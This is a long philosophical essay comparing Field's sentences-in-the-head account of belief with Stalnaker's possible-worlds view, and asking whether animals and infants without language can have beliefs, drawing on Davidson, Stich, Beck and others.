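In *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Stanley quotes a slightly different version, from *Inquiry*, in which either the fact that P or something that entails P can cause the state. This addition is sensible, because a lorry blocking the road may cause Anna to believe that something is blocking it.

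Much depends on which conditions are normal, which Stalnaker regards as an empirical question to be answered by studying the creature. Stanley cites the philosopher Barry Loewer's requirement that an account of this kind describe the conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings, since otherwise it assumes what it was supposed to explain. An engineer can easily meet this requirement for a fuel gauge. It is harder to meet for Priestley, who believed that burning things give off phlogiston, because we would have to describe conditions under which he would have believed this only if it were true. We couldn't describe them as conditions in which his evidence wasn't misleading, because evidence misleads by representing things wrongly, and representation is what the account is supposed to explain. To satisfy a materialist, Stalnaker's account still needs a physical description of normal conditions,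 much as Field's 1978 account needed a physical explanation of reference.

Carrying information isn't enough for belief. A tree's rings indicate its age, but the tree has no beliefs about its age. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker adds that someone who believes that P is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. Similarly, someone who desires something is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, as believing* and desiring* were, and a functionalist can deal with the circularity in the same way.

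Field and Stalnaker agree that belief has a functional half and a half concerned with content, but they disagree about the second half. According to the dissertation *Stalnaker and Field on Truth and Intentionality* (1990), Field assimilates thought to language, while Stalnaker takes measurement as his model. We can say that a metal bar is at 20 degrees without expecting to find a "2" and a "0" inside it. Likewise, a reporter can use a that-clause to pick out a state of Anna without expecting to find words in her.

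### Angus consults his map

In Stalnaker's example, Angus may store geographical information as a mental map. He wanted to go from Edinburgh to either London or Liverpool, whichever was the shorter trip, and he went to Liverpool. It seems plain that he believed Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London.

A defender of sentences in the head can treat this belief like Anna's belief about aardvarks and aircraft carriers. Angus hasn't stored the sentence, but he would form it if somebody asked him, so he believes it implicitly. Stalnaker replies that this is speculation too. Angus has to represent the structure of an English question to understand it, but that is information about a sentence. The information about the cities can stay in the map, which he consults before saying "yes".

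This shows that Angus could answer without ever storing a sentence about the distances. Still, when he answers, he has a representation of an English sentence and is ready to accept it, so someone who thinks belief requires a sentence in the head might count him as believing* it from then on. But that wouldn't explain how he planned the journey, which he could have done without anyone asking him anything.

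The example counts most against the strong version of (c), which says that a belief report must match the structure of the believer's inner sentences. It would also count against (b), the claim that human believers have inner sentences that serve as their beliefs, if psychologists found that real people store geographical information as Angus does. An example against (a), the claim that nothing without inner sentences could be a believer, would have to describe someone who stores everything in maps or another non-sentence format and still seems to have beliefs.

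Public language can affect what a belief is about even if the believer doesn't store it as a sentence. In an example Stalnaker borrows from Dennett, someone learns that Balzac was married in Berdichev, a place they had never heard of. The hearer might record this by adding a mark to a mental map. The mark is about Berdichev only because the speaker's word referred to that town. If the word had referred to Novokuznetsk, the same mark would have been about Novokuznetsk.

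### Thinkers who never speak

If belief reports don't describe stored sentences, perhaps they describe how the believer would put the belief into words. On this proposal, the report about Angus is true because he is willing to say "yes" to the English sentence about the distances. Stalnaker finds this more promising than the strong version of (c), but he rejects it, using an imaginary species of Martians as a counterexample.

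These Martians hatch from eggs long after their only parent has died, and none of them meets another. They are highly intelligent, and they observe, calculate, run experiments and form hypotheses about their planet's history. Their memories are so good that they never need to write anything down. If a belief report is about what the believer is disposed to say, every report of a Martian's beliefs is false. We could say instead that the report is about what the Martian would say if it had a language, but that would depend on which language we imagined it learning.

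Davidson, who thought belief depends on interpreting speech, would deny that the Martians have beliefs. Stalnaker offers to call their states "schmeliefs". Whatever we call them, the states carry information about the planet and guide what the Martians do there.

The Martian example doesn't count against (a), (b) or (c) as stated, because Stalnaker allows that Martians may think in an inner language. It counts only against versions that require the sentences to belong to a public language, such as the analysis on which Pierre believed a sentence of French or English. Field's 1978 formula requires a sentence in some internal system, so a Martian can qualify as a believer under it. A Martian can also qualify under his later formula, provided a reporter can translate the Martian's inner sentences without any conversations as evidence.

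### Everyone believes every theorem

Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible circumstances, usually called possible worlds, in which the belief would be true. All necessary truths therefore have the same content. Stanley observes that on this view there is only one mathematical truth, and everybody knows it, because everybody knows that 0 = 0.

Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, shows that the trouble spreads beyond people who think about mathematics. Applied to Anna, his argument runs as follows:

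1. Anna believes that the bridge is closed.
2. Seventeen is prime in every possible world.
3. So "The bridge is closed" is true in exactly the same worlds as "The bridge is closed and seventeen is prime", and the two have the same content.
4. So Anna believes that the bridge is closed and seventeen is prime.
5. Anyone who believes two things joined by "and" believes each of them.
6. So Anna believes that seventeen is prime.

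We could replace the claim about seventeen with any theorem, including the one about the angles of a triangle. Mathematical mistakes are also a problem. Suppose a schoolboy thinks that seven times eight is 54. There is no world in which this is true, so every proposition follows from it, and by the same reasoning he believes everything. Since nobody believes everything, it would follow that nobody has ever made a mistake in multiplication.

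Field's formula can account for these cases. The boy believes* a sentence that means that seven times eight is 54, and he need not believe* its consequences unless they are obvious. Someone can believe* "Seventeen is prime" without believing* the sentence about triangles, because the two sentences have different parts.

Stalnaker thinks we shouldn't give up his notion of content just because of these examples, since he has an argument for it. A state that indicates one thing also indicates whatever is necessarily equivalent to it. People who are deciding what to do, or trying to find something out, need to distinguish the possibilities in front of them, but he says that how they represent those possibilities is not essential. The argument is convincing for Anna, who has to choose between the bridge and the ferry, but less convincing for a mathematician trying to find out whether a conjecture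 is true. Only one answer to her question is possible, so she can't be distinguishing between two sets of possible worlds, at least not in any obvious way.

### Is the missing information about words?

Stalnaker answers that the believer is distinguishing between possible worlds that differ in what representations mean. He starts with O'Leary, who doesn't believe that a fortnight is a period of fourteen days. O'Leary lacks the information that "fortnight" means fourteen days, which is a contingent fact about English, but he isn't wrong about time.

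Stalnaker generalizes from this. If someone believes one thing and not another, and both have the same content, she can't know that they have the same content, so she doesn't fully know the content of at least one of them. She lacks information about a representation, and reports about her mathematical beliefs can be about that information. Stalnaker still holds that everyone believes the one necessary proposition, but denies that this makes it true to say that Anna believes every theorem.

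When someone learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, she learns about the sky, so it may seem odd to treat all such ignorance as ignorance about language. Stalnaker agrees that she learns about the sky, but points out that the same discovery can also be about language. *Assertion Revisited* describes what O'Leary might think the world is like if he doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. One body appears in the evening and is called "Hesperus", and another appears in the morning and is called "Phosphorus". Suppose that in this world the morning body is Mars. The table gives the truth value of "Hesperus is Phosphorus", depending on which world fixes the meanings of the names and which world we are describing.

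| | Describing the actual world | Describing O'Leary's imagined world |
|---|---|---|
| Names as used in the actual world | true | true |
| Names as used in O'Leary's imagined world | false | false |

Each row has the same truth value throughout, because Venus is necessarily Venus and necessarily not Mars. But the diagonal from top left to bottom right goes from true to false. It shows, for each world, whether the sentence as people use it in that world is true there. Stalnaker calls this the diagonal proposition. It is contingent, so someone who accepts it rules out the world with two bodies.

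This works well for planets, because we can describe in detail what O'Leary has ruled out. It's less clear what the answer means for theorems, and Speaks objects that it doesn't even avoid the result that everyone believes them. His example is Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to the same power. Call the sentence that states it F. On Stalnaker's proposal, to say that Nora believes the theorem is to say that she believes that F is true. Suppose Nora has never heard of a proof but understands F, so she believes that F means that no such numbers exist. F is true in every world where it means that, because the theorem is necessary. By the reasoning about Anna, Nora believes that F is true, and so she believes the theorem.

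Stalnaker can deny that Nora knows, in the relevant sense, what F means. She knows what the words mean and how they combine in English, which is enough to understand the question. But she hasn't worked out that a sentence built in this way has the content shared by all necessary truths.

An objection associated with Field makes this hard to maintain. The facts about the words, together with the rules for combining them, settle what F says. There is no possible world in which all those facts hold and F is false. If Nora believes all of them, and people believe everything that follows from what they believe, then she believes that F is true. The only response left seems to be that Nora holds these beliefs in separate belief states, each of which rules out some worlds, and that she would have to combine the states to reach the conclusion. This describes fairly well what people do when they prove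 things. But these states look rather like Field's stored sentences, since she can have each without the others and combining them takes work.

The Martians also show that Stalnaker's answer is closer to Field's than it first appears. Stalnaker grants that a Martian may have worked out that seventeen is prime without having proved the theorem about triangles. Since the Martian has no words, any representation it lacks information about must be one of its own. If it had no structured representations, it would have nothing of the right kind to be ignorant about. Both philosophers can therefore conclude that the Martian has structured representations of numbers, though Field says that it believes* them and Stalnaker says that its beliefs are about them.

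In *Robert Stalnaker, Inquiry* (1986), Field called the book interesting and well argued, but he didn't adopt its account of content. Stanley thinks Field persuasively answered some of the book's criticisms of him. Koons presents Field's evaluation of Stalnaker as a stage in Field's development of a deflationary account of content. The two projects share a difficulty. If nobody can say in physical terms what normal conditions are, or what reference is, a materialist has some reason to wonder whether content needs either kind of explanation.

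### Sentences as labels

A theory can also draw fine distinctions between beliefs without assuming there are sentences in the head. Loar (1983), in *Must Beliefs be Sentences?*, compares two strategies for explaining what beliefs are about. The first starts with the meanings of inner sentences, as Field did. The second is a functionalist theory that starts with reports of belief and desire and treats them as more basic than anything linguistic. Loar says both sides agree that belief fits into nature, so the dispute isn't about that.

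A functionalist of the second kind uses the same sort of principles that define believing* and desiring*, but states them directly for beliefs and desires, without mentioning inner sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loar emphasizes links with perception and action more than links with inference and assertion, where sentences seem most useful. The that-clauses in the principles serve as labels, which can apply to any set of inner states related in the right way.

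*Beliefs and sentences in the head* (1989) tries to show that labels are not enough. It argues that to find out what someone believes, we have to match the causal relations between her states with inferences in a natural language. If the match is good, we are entitled to treat the causal relations as inferences. Only things with syntax can stand in inferential relations, so the paper concludes that her beliefs are sentences in her brain.

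It is doubtful that thinking must use syntax just because its results match inferences we could write in sentences. If we mix equal amounts of water at 20 and 40 degrees, we get water at 30 degrees, which matches a calculation we could do on paper, but it doesn't follow that the water contains numerals. A defender of sentences could fairly reply that temperature varies in only one way, while beliefs share parts in endless combinations. But this reply repeats the argument from systematicity, which supports structure more directly than it supports sentences.

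Fodor and Harman replied to Loar in the proceedings of the same 1982 meeting. In *A Reply to Brian Loar's "Must Beliefs Be Sentences?"*, Fodor (1982) argues that Loar makes too much of the difference between the two strategies, because the only version of functionalism likely to work treats beliefs as relations to mental representations. Fodor also answers Loar's objections to the idea that a belief's truth-conditions are what it would indicate under ideal conditions. He thinks the objections are not decisive. If they were, they would presumably count against Stalnaker's view too.

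Harman (1982), in *Beliefs and Concepts*, holds that concepts have roles in thought but the beliefs that use them do not. This is easy to accept for many beliefs. Anna's belief that a heron has nested on the bridge may never lead her to do anything, but she uses her concept of a bridge whenever she plans a journey. Harman allows that the structure we find in a belief may depend on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the believer, but he denies that we could do without concepts altogether. He agrees with Field only in part, because he also thinks that a theory of truth-conditions, which was half of Field's 1978 account, doesn't help explain the roles of concepts.

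Harman probably has the strongest reply to Loar. The functionalist's principles use forms such as "P" and "if P then Q" to cover an unlimited number of beliefs, so they pick out beliefs by their structure. Something in the believer has to make the right states follow one another, and this again supports the view that the states have recurring parts.

### Patterns of behaviour and reaction

Dispositionalists hold that the inner workings matter only because of what they enable the believer to do. To believe that the bridge is closed is to be disposed, for example, to say so when asked, to be surprised to see a car driving across, and to rely on the closure when making plans. Lena has all of these dispositions, whether she uses a sentence or a map. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has the corresponding dispositions about field goals, so dispositionalists reject (a). They can accept (b) as a fact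 about how humans come to have their dispositions.

Some dispositionalists hoped to describe belief entirely in terms of outward behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man in Moscow in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but takes care never to show it. More recent dispositionalists include private reactions, such as his silent disapproval when he reads the newspaper, and mention his other beliefs and desires. This makes their account more believable, but it no longer helps a materialist much with Brentano's problem, because it explains one mental state by others.

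Interpretationists explain belief in terms of behaviour that an observer could interpret. On Dennett's view, someone has a belief if attributing it reveals a pattern in her behaviour that we would otherwise miss. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and buys tins of food. A physicist could in principle predict each movement, but he would miss what they have in common, which is that Heddy thinks a hurricane may be coming. Sometimes two sets of beliefs fit a person's behaviour equally well, and Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which set she has.

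These views deal easily with the mathematical examples. Someone who believes that seventeen is prime but not the theorem about triangles will answer one question confidently and hesitate over the other. It is harder for these views to explain which belief somebody acted on. Suppose Anna believes both that the bridge is closed and that the ferry is cheaper, and either belief alone would have led her to take the ferry. On Tuesday she takes it because of the price, without thinking about the bridge. Her pattern of dispositions includes both beliefs, and it would have been the same if she had gone because of the bridge. What would have differed is what happened inside her that morning. A liberal dispositionalist can mention her passing thoughts, but if people sometimes act on beliefs that don't come to mind, he will also need to say something about the inner workings.

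### Is a map a kind of sentence?

Field's argument for structure required inner representations to have parts that refer to things, and to combine in ways that determine when the whole is true. A map can meet this requirement. Suppose Angus's map has three dots, for Edinburgh, Liverpool and London, and a centimetre stands for 100 kilometres. The Edinburgh dot is 2.8 centimetres from the Liverpool dot and 5.3 from the London dot. We can give a Tarski-style rule for such maps, on which a map is accurate if and only if, for any two dots, the distance between them in centimetres, multiplied by 100, is the distance in kilometres between the places they refer to. With this rule and a list of what the dots refer to, we can work out which distances any arrangement of them represents.

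Maps also explain the facts that led Fodor to posit sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a system that can show a river north of a mountain can normally show the mountain north of the river, and there is no limit to the number of maps one can make from the same few symbols. Maps are also easier to update than sentences. If we move a mountain further north on a map, its distance from the coast and the direction to it from every village change at once. Someone who replaces "The peak is 15 km north of the river" with "The peak is 20 km north of the river" has to work out all the consequences.

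Sentences are better than maps at leaving things open. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open their number and shape, but it's hard to draw the lakes without deciding both. People also have inconsistent beliefs, which are easy to store as two sentences but hard to put on one map. And it isn't clear how to draw a conditional belief, such as Ned's belief that Paul will be in Pittsburgh if Ned holds a conference there.

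If we let "sentence" in Field's formula cover maps, we have to change the rest of the formula too. Angus's map gives three distances. It follows from them that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, but that isn't what the map means. His belief would have to count as an obvious consequence of what he has stored, as Anna's belief about aardvarks did. The later formula fits even less well, since nobody translates a map as a sentence. Field's test of covering up one premise to see whether the conclusion still appears has no exact counterpart either, because if we cover the dot for Liverpool, Angus loses every belief about where Liverpool is.

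The broader thesis still excludes a believer whose states have no parts in common. It also requires more than the right pattern of behaviour, so Rudolfo might not satisfy it. But it no longer explains how people reason with "if", or how they can believe one theorem without another. Some philosophers doubt that map-like and language-like structure differ in any important way. If they are right, Field loses little by including maps, but "sentence" then means hardly more than "representation with parts".

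People may well use both maps and sentences. Angus might keep the distances on a map and also store the sentence "If Liverpool is nearer than London, the ticket to Liverpool is cheaper." To conclude that the ticket to Liverpool is cheaper, he has to read off the map that Liverpool is nearer and connect this with the first half of the sentence. He can do this only if something in him links the dot for Liverpool with the word "Liverpool".

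## Can the account allow beliefs to animals and infants?

A dog watches a cat run up a tree, then stands at the foot of the tree and barks. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the tree. Field's 1978 formula doesn't require the dog to be able to say so. It requires a sentence in some internal system of representation, and the dog, like the solitary Martians, might have such a system without a public language. But the dog might still not satisfy the formula, because something in its head could work just as a belief does and yet match no sentence that an English speaker could put after "believes that".

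### Both halves of the formula, applied to a dog

To believe* a sentence, the dog needs an inner state with the functional role of a belief. Its barking is only weak evidence of such a state. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, warn against inferring beliefs from single pieces of behaviour. The smell of oleic acid makes some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, though the behaviour could suggest that they know the nestmates are dead. The ant's state both registers something and directs a response. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu representations".

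Even an animal that learns may have only states of this kind. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, leads the predator away and then flies off. The bird can learn that certain people are harmless, but this changes only what triggers the display. Once it has classified somebody near the nest as a predator, it uses that information only to perform the display.

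The effects of a belief depend on what else the believer thinks and wants, so a belief isn't tied to one action in this way. We should therefore ask what else the dog can do with its information about the cat. If it is afraid of this cat, does it keep away from the tree? If it has learned that cats in this tree escape over the shed roof, does it wait by the shed? Each "yes" would suggest a state that combines with different desires and other information, as believing* requires.

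Starzak and Newen think this flexibility comes in degrees, so a state can be more or less like a belief. One animal may have both more and less flexible states. Vervet monkeys flee from eagles, snakes and leopards in different ways, and their representation of each predator is closely tied to the matching response. But they use what they know about social relations for many purposes.

Field also needs the dog's state to have parts. The part that stands for the cat should recur when the dog learns that the cat is under the shed, and the part that stands for the tree should recur when it learns that a squirrel is in the tree. Psychologists test animals for an ability even closer to reasoning with sentences. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows the animal that one cup is empty. An animal that reasons "A or B, not A, so B" will choose the other cup, but so will an animal that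 just avoids empty cups.

A version with four cups avoids this problem. The experimenter hides one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups and then shows the animal that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain food, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of containing any. An animal that merely avoids empty cups has no reason to prefer the cup that must contain food, so one that does prefer it has apparently connected what it saw with what it already knew about the pair. This would be good evidence of inference, though it wouldn't show that the animal has an inner word for "or".

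Even if the dog does well on all these tests, its inner sentence still has to mean that the cat is in the tree. On the 1978 version, this depends on what the sentence's parts refer to. The part for the cat looks easy, because that very cat caused the dog to form the sentence. The part for the tree is harder. If the dog would react the same way to a telegraph pole with a cat on top, perhaps this part applies to any tall thing that cats climb and dogs can't.

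On Field's later version, the sentence in the dog's head has to translate as the reporter's sentence "The cat is in the tree". The reporter would infer from that sentence that the cat is in a plant and that it is not in the house. The dog presumably makes the second inference, since it doesn't look in the house, but not the first. Whether the two sentences match closely enough depends, as with human believers, on why somebody wants to know. The match seems close enough for explaining why the dog is barking at this tree and not the next one.

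### Davidson's argument from the concept of belief

If Donald Davidson was right, nothing without a language has beliefs, so the account doesn't need to allow them to animals and infants that lack one. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies reconstructs Davidson's main argument from two of his papers. "Propositional attitudes" are beliefs, desires, hopes and the like.

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
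2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has a language.

Davidson meant a public language, one that its users can speak and understand. He supported the second premise by connecting belief with objective truth. He thought a believer must grasp that the world may differ from how she takes it to be. He supported the third by arguing that people get the idea of an objective world from sharing that world, and a way of thinking about it, with somebody else. Roskies doubts that this sharing requires speech, because two creatures can attend to the same thing and act on it together without using words.

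Davidson also had a quicker argument. Following the philosopher Norman Malcolm, he pointed out that we can't credit a dog with the thought that a cat ran up the maple, as opposed to the thought that it ran up the tree. He argued that belief needs language because beliefs, like sentences, have definite contents. As Roskies notes, this follows only if language alone can have definite content. And even if thought did have to be linguistic, Fodor's inner code might count as a language. Field can make the same reply.

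The main argument is harder to dismiss. Roskies objects that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both its second and third premises true. On a demanding interpretation, having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Many psychologists think children reach this point at about four. But a child of two or three can already say "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be absurd to deny that she has beliefs. So on this interpretation the second premise is false. Some psychologists reply that the usual tests are too demanding for young children, and that children understand false belief before they can talk. If they are right, the third premise is false instead.

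On an undemanding interpretation, having the concept of belief is just grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be. Davidson suggested that surprise is a sign of this, since a surprised creature has apparently noticed that the world doesn't fit what it believed. The suggestion was risky for him, because psychologists can test for something like surprise in creatures that don't speak.

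In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this to be surprise, and it comes more than a year before language. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys and other primates. If surprise really shows that a creature has the concept of belief, a creature can have that concept without a language.

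Davidson could answer that looking longer isn't surprise in his sense. He said that having the concept of belief means having a belief about some belief. Roskies suggests that the infant may compare a mental image of two toys with the scene in front of her, and trust her eyes. That would explain why she stares without requiring her to think about her earlier state of mind. This weakens Roskies's use of the experiment, but it doesn't help Davidson much. If surprise requires thoughts about one's own beliefs, he has to explain why a creature without such thoughts couldn't believe anything. Roskies finds no argument for this claim, and it seems backwards, since presumably a creature must be able to believe something before it can have beliefs about its beliefs.

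Fellows (2000), in *Animal Belief*, finds Davidson's reasoning inadequate and tries to fill this gap with a related argument for the same conclusion. He holds that a believer must be able to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and changes in belief from changes in the world. Suppose the dog looks up and no longer sees a cat in the tree. Either the cat has left, or it was never there and the dog was wrong. To tell these apart, the dog would have to consider what would have happened if things had been different, and Fellows thinks it needs language for that.

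He may be right about what the dog can't do. It may simply replace "cat in tree" with "no cat in tree" and go home, without keeping a record of whether it changed its mind or the cat moved. But Field's principles don't require such a record. A state that perception can create and remove, and that guides action in between, already meets much of what they require of believing*.

### The infant and the two boxes

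A third interpretation, intermediate between Roskies's two, is that having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to others. Animals seem to have part of this ability. Low-ranking chimpanzees, for example, are more willing to approach food when a dominant animal can't see it, which suggests that they distinguish between what others have and haven't seen. Roskies admits that there is no compelling evidence that any animal attributes beliefs specifically, so she turns to human infants for such evidence.

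She relies on an experiment that Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published in 2005. Fifteen-month-old infants watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. In the crucial condition, the toy then moved to the other box while the actor couldn't see it. The actor came back and reached into one of the boxes, and the experimenters measured how long the infants went on looking. The infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box that contained the toy than when she reached into the empty box where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, whereas infants who considered only where the toy was should have expected her to reach into the box that contained it.

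If this is what happened, infants who can say only a few words already treat other people as having something like beliefs. But the infants could also have been following a simpler rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. Roskies calls this the least well established evidence she uses, and she allows that the infants may be attributing something simpler than belief. Later attempts to replicate infant false-belief findings have had mixed results, and several laboratories have failed to replicate them.

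These failures give Davidson only limited help. Even if the infants understood nothing about false belief and children acquire the concept at four, the three-year-old still thinks that the ball is under the bed, so believers need not have the demanding concept. Davidson can again claim that this concept requires language. That may well be true, but it doesn't apply to creatures that believe things about balls and cats without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

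For the same reason, Field's account doesn't depend on the result of the experiment with the boxes. An infant can believe* a sentence about a toy without believing* a sentence about what the actor thinks. Wynn's experiment is more relevant to whether infants believe* anything, but it doesn't settle the question. The infants evidently retained some information about the toys behind the screen, but we only see them look longer because of it. As the plover's display suggested, a state that carries information with only one use may not be a belief. If the infant also reached behind the screen for the second toy, or looked there when she wanted it, we would have better reason to call her state a belief.

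### What does Fido think is in the yard?

Davidson tried to show that animals have no beliefs. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raised a different difficulty, that we can't say what they believe. A dog called Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. It seems obvious that he believes a meaty bone is buried there. But Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. The collarbone of a blue whale wouldn't interest him. A plastic bone covered with suitably flavoured soy protein would fool him, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We wouldn't say that a person this ignorant about bones had beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying.

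The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that when we say what a dog believes, we pick out the things its belief is about without claiming to use the dog's own concepts, which animal psychologists may one day discover. Stich replies that no amount of research would help. Suppose psychologists found the exact combination of shapes, textures and organic molecules that makes Fido treat something as a bone. We still couldn't report that Fido believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, because only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and chemistry could believe that.

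Stich concluded in 1979 that the question whether animals have beliefs has no answer, and he adopted his young son's verdict: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." We expect a belief to play a certain role in a creature's psychology, and we also expect to be able to say what its content is. People's beliefs normally meet both expectations. A dog can have a state that plays the role, but we can't say what its content is, and our concept of belief doesn't determine which expectation matters more.

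Stich didn't think that our inability to report a belief proves that the belief doesn't exist. If it did, a future scientist explaining to her students a theory unlike any we know would be expressing no beliefs. Starzak and Newen treat this as the main difference between Stich and Davidson, though they acknowledge that other philosophers read Stich as denying that animals have any beliefs. Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its place among endless other beliefs, most of them true. He wondered whether ancient people who knew nothing of the solar system could have been thinking about the earth when they called it flat. If content requires so many other beliefs, Fido's states have no content. Stich requires only that the believer share enough beliefs with the *reporter*, so if a creature has few beliefs, or strange ones, they may have contents that we can't express.

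Field's 1978 formula gives some reason to resist Davidson here. If words refer through their causal history, the ancients could have been wrong about nearly everything to do with the earth and still have been thinking about it. Fido's representation of his master might refer to him in the same way, however little Fido knows about employment or income tax.

Stich worries that a belief we can't express would be neither true nor false, so that it would make no sense to call Fido's inferences rational. On the 1978 version of Field's account, this doesn't follow, because Fido's inner sentence has truth-conditions if its parts refer to things, whether or not we can state those conditions in English. On the later version, Stich's worry is justified, because a reporter can call Fido's sentence true or false only if it translates into one of her own. If it doesn't, she can still say that he believes*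 it.

The reporter might avoid this problem by adding a word to her language. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich invents "furrel" for everything that Fido treats as he treats squirrels, including a squirrel-shaped machine like the mechanical rabbits at a dog track. Suppose Fido chases the machine up an oak. We can say that he wrongly believes a squirrel is up there, or that he rightly believes a furrel is. Stich thinks that common sense has no comfortable answer. So the new word lets the reporter describe Fido's belief, but she may have no good way to choose between that description and the one that uses "squirrel".

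By the time of that book, Stich had come to think the question about animals had an answer. If someone asks why Fido is barking at the oak, it is true to say that he believes the squirrel is up there. If a sceptic then asks whether Fido knows that squirrels are animals, a stricter standard applies, and the same words may now be false. Because belief reports are claims about similarity, one can be true of Fido even though no report gives the exact content of his belief.

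Starzak and Newen defend such rough reports by pointing out that we accept them for people. For example, a mother may say that her son thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict, although he doesn't know his teacher's name. But the boy, like Tom with "Eisenhower", lacks only a name, while the difficulty in Fido's case is with the words "squirrel" and "bone". Their comparison with people from very different cultures is closer to Fido's case, because those people may lack many of the background beliefs that give our words their meaning, and we still explain what they do by saying what they believe.

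### Counting without numerals

Stich attributes the difficulty to the contents of animals' thoughts, while the philosopher Jacob Beck attributes it to their format. *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* assumes that animals do have thoughts and considers four explanations for why we can't state them precisely: we may not have had enough time to study them, animals can't tell us, their thoughts may have unfamiliar contents, or the thoughts may be in a format that isn't linguistic. Beck prefers the last explanation. If the contents were merely unfamiliar, we could hope to coin words for them, as Stich did with "furrel", but new words wouldn't turn a thought in another format into a sentence.

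The sense of quantity is a good example, and one Beck has used himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, he argues from pigeons' ability to compare quantities that some mental content is nonconceptual, meaning that a creature can have it without the concepts needed to state it. In a classic experiment in the 1950s, the psychologist Francis Mechner gave rats food if they pressed one lever at least a set number of times and then switched to another. When the number was 4, the rats usually switched after about 4 presses. When it was 16, they switched after about 16, but with much more variation. The rats seem to track number as one might track the amount of water in an unmarked glass, less accurately as the level rises.

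It is hard to say exactly what a rat believes when it switches levers after sixteen presses. "It has pressed sixteen times" is too exact, because the rat might have switched just as readily after fifteen or seventeen. "Between thirteen and nineteen times" gives the belief sharp limits that it doesn't have. "About sixteen times" is better, but a person who thinks this has the number sixteen in mind and can tell it from seventeen, which may not be true of the rat. A statistician could describe the spread of the rat's counts with a curve, but attributing the curve to the rat would credit it with statistical concepts it doesn't have.

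The example also raises the question of whether the rat believes* any sentence at all. A person who stores numbers as numerals and can work out that 40 is less than 50 can also work out that 49 is less than 50. An animal with only a rough sense of quantity may manage the first comparison and fail at the second. We would not expect this if the animal were building inner sentences from the same few symbols. A rough magnitude is even less like a sentence than Angus's map, which at least had a separate dot for each city. Elsewhere Beck describes a category of "nonpropositional cognition", between perception and propositional thought, which he considers crucial to understanding infants and animals. If the rat's state belongs there, Field's formula implies that the rat has no belief about how often it has pressed the lever, because there is no sentence for it to believe*.

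This would be a stronger result than the one Beck argues for, which concerns only what we can say. It would also apply to people. Starzak and Newen quote Beck's observation that we can't find the right words for some of our own basic representations, and that we distort their contents when we try. Someone who glances at two flocks of birds may see that the left one is larger without having any number in mind. Unlike the pigeon, which can only peck, she can put part of this into a sentence, "There are more on the left." But if the glance alone makes her point her camera to the left before she has formed any sentence, it seems arbitrary to say that she believed nothing until she formed one.

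In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (2019), Beck argues that we cannot, even in principle. He is right if knowing what an animal thinks means knowing it exactly. But we can't put everything on a map into words either, and we can still truly say that it shows Edinburgh closer to Liverpool than to London. Similarly, we may truly say that the rat thinks it has pressed more than four times.

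Reports like this say which circumstances would fit the animal's state but not what format the state has. Stalnaker thinks of content this way. The dissertation *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) uses his possible worlds to address this problem, since they don't make content depend on language. The approach deals well with format, but it can't make the rat's count more precise, because it isn't definite whether a world with seventeen presses fits the rat's state.

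### Narrowing the content down

Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, thinks that one objection from Stich and Davidson has never been answered. In his version, it is empty to say that animals have beliefs, because without language nothing makes it the case that an animal believes one thing rather than another.

Starzak and Newen reject the first step. They argue that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs by seeing how flexibly it uses information, and only then ask what it believes. Glock accepts the first step but rejects the second. He thinks we can't avoid the first step by attributing "naked" beliefs, whose content is left unspecified, or by appealing to other formats. But he argues that a thing can appear to an animal in one way rather than another without the help of words, and that we can find out which way by studying what the animal needs and can do, since this rules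 out some of the candidates.

The method works quite well on Davidson's dog. If the dog can't tell maples from oaks, and nothing it needs depends on the difference, it doesn't think that the cat is in the maple. If it searches the branches of trees for cats but never looks up at telegraph poles, it doesn't just think that the cat is up something tall. If it loses interest as soon as it smells that the "cat" is a toy, it was after a cat and not a cat-shaped object. That leaves "The cat is in the tree" and perhaps a few similar sentences, such as "The cat is up there among the leaves." Glock accepts that some uncertainty will remain, but denies that it prevents us from attributing beliefs to animals.

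Needs can also help with the squirrel and the furrel. If Fido hunts in order to eat, a machine is no use to him, which is a reason to say that he mistook it for a squirrel. If he just enjoys the chase, a machine serves him equally well, so his needs don't settle whether he made a mistake. This may be one of the cases that nothing can settle.

Field's 1978 formula suggests that Glock and his opponents disagree less than they appear to. An archaeologist may be able to tell that the marks on a clay tablet are writing before anyone can read them, because certain signs recur in certain positions. Similarly, a psychologist could have good evidence that a dog believes* something before she knew what it meant, so Starzak and Newen are right about the order of discovery. But the marks are writing only if they mean something. Likewise, on Field's formula the dog believes something only if its inner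 sentence means something, and on that point the formula supports Glock.

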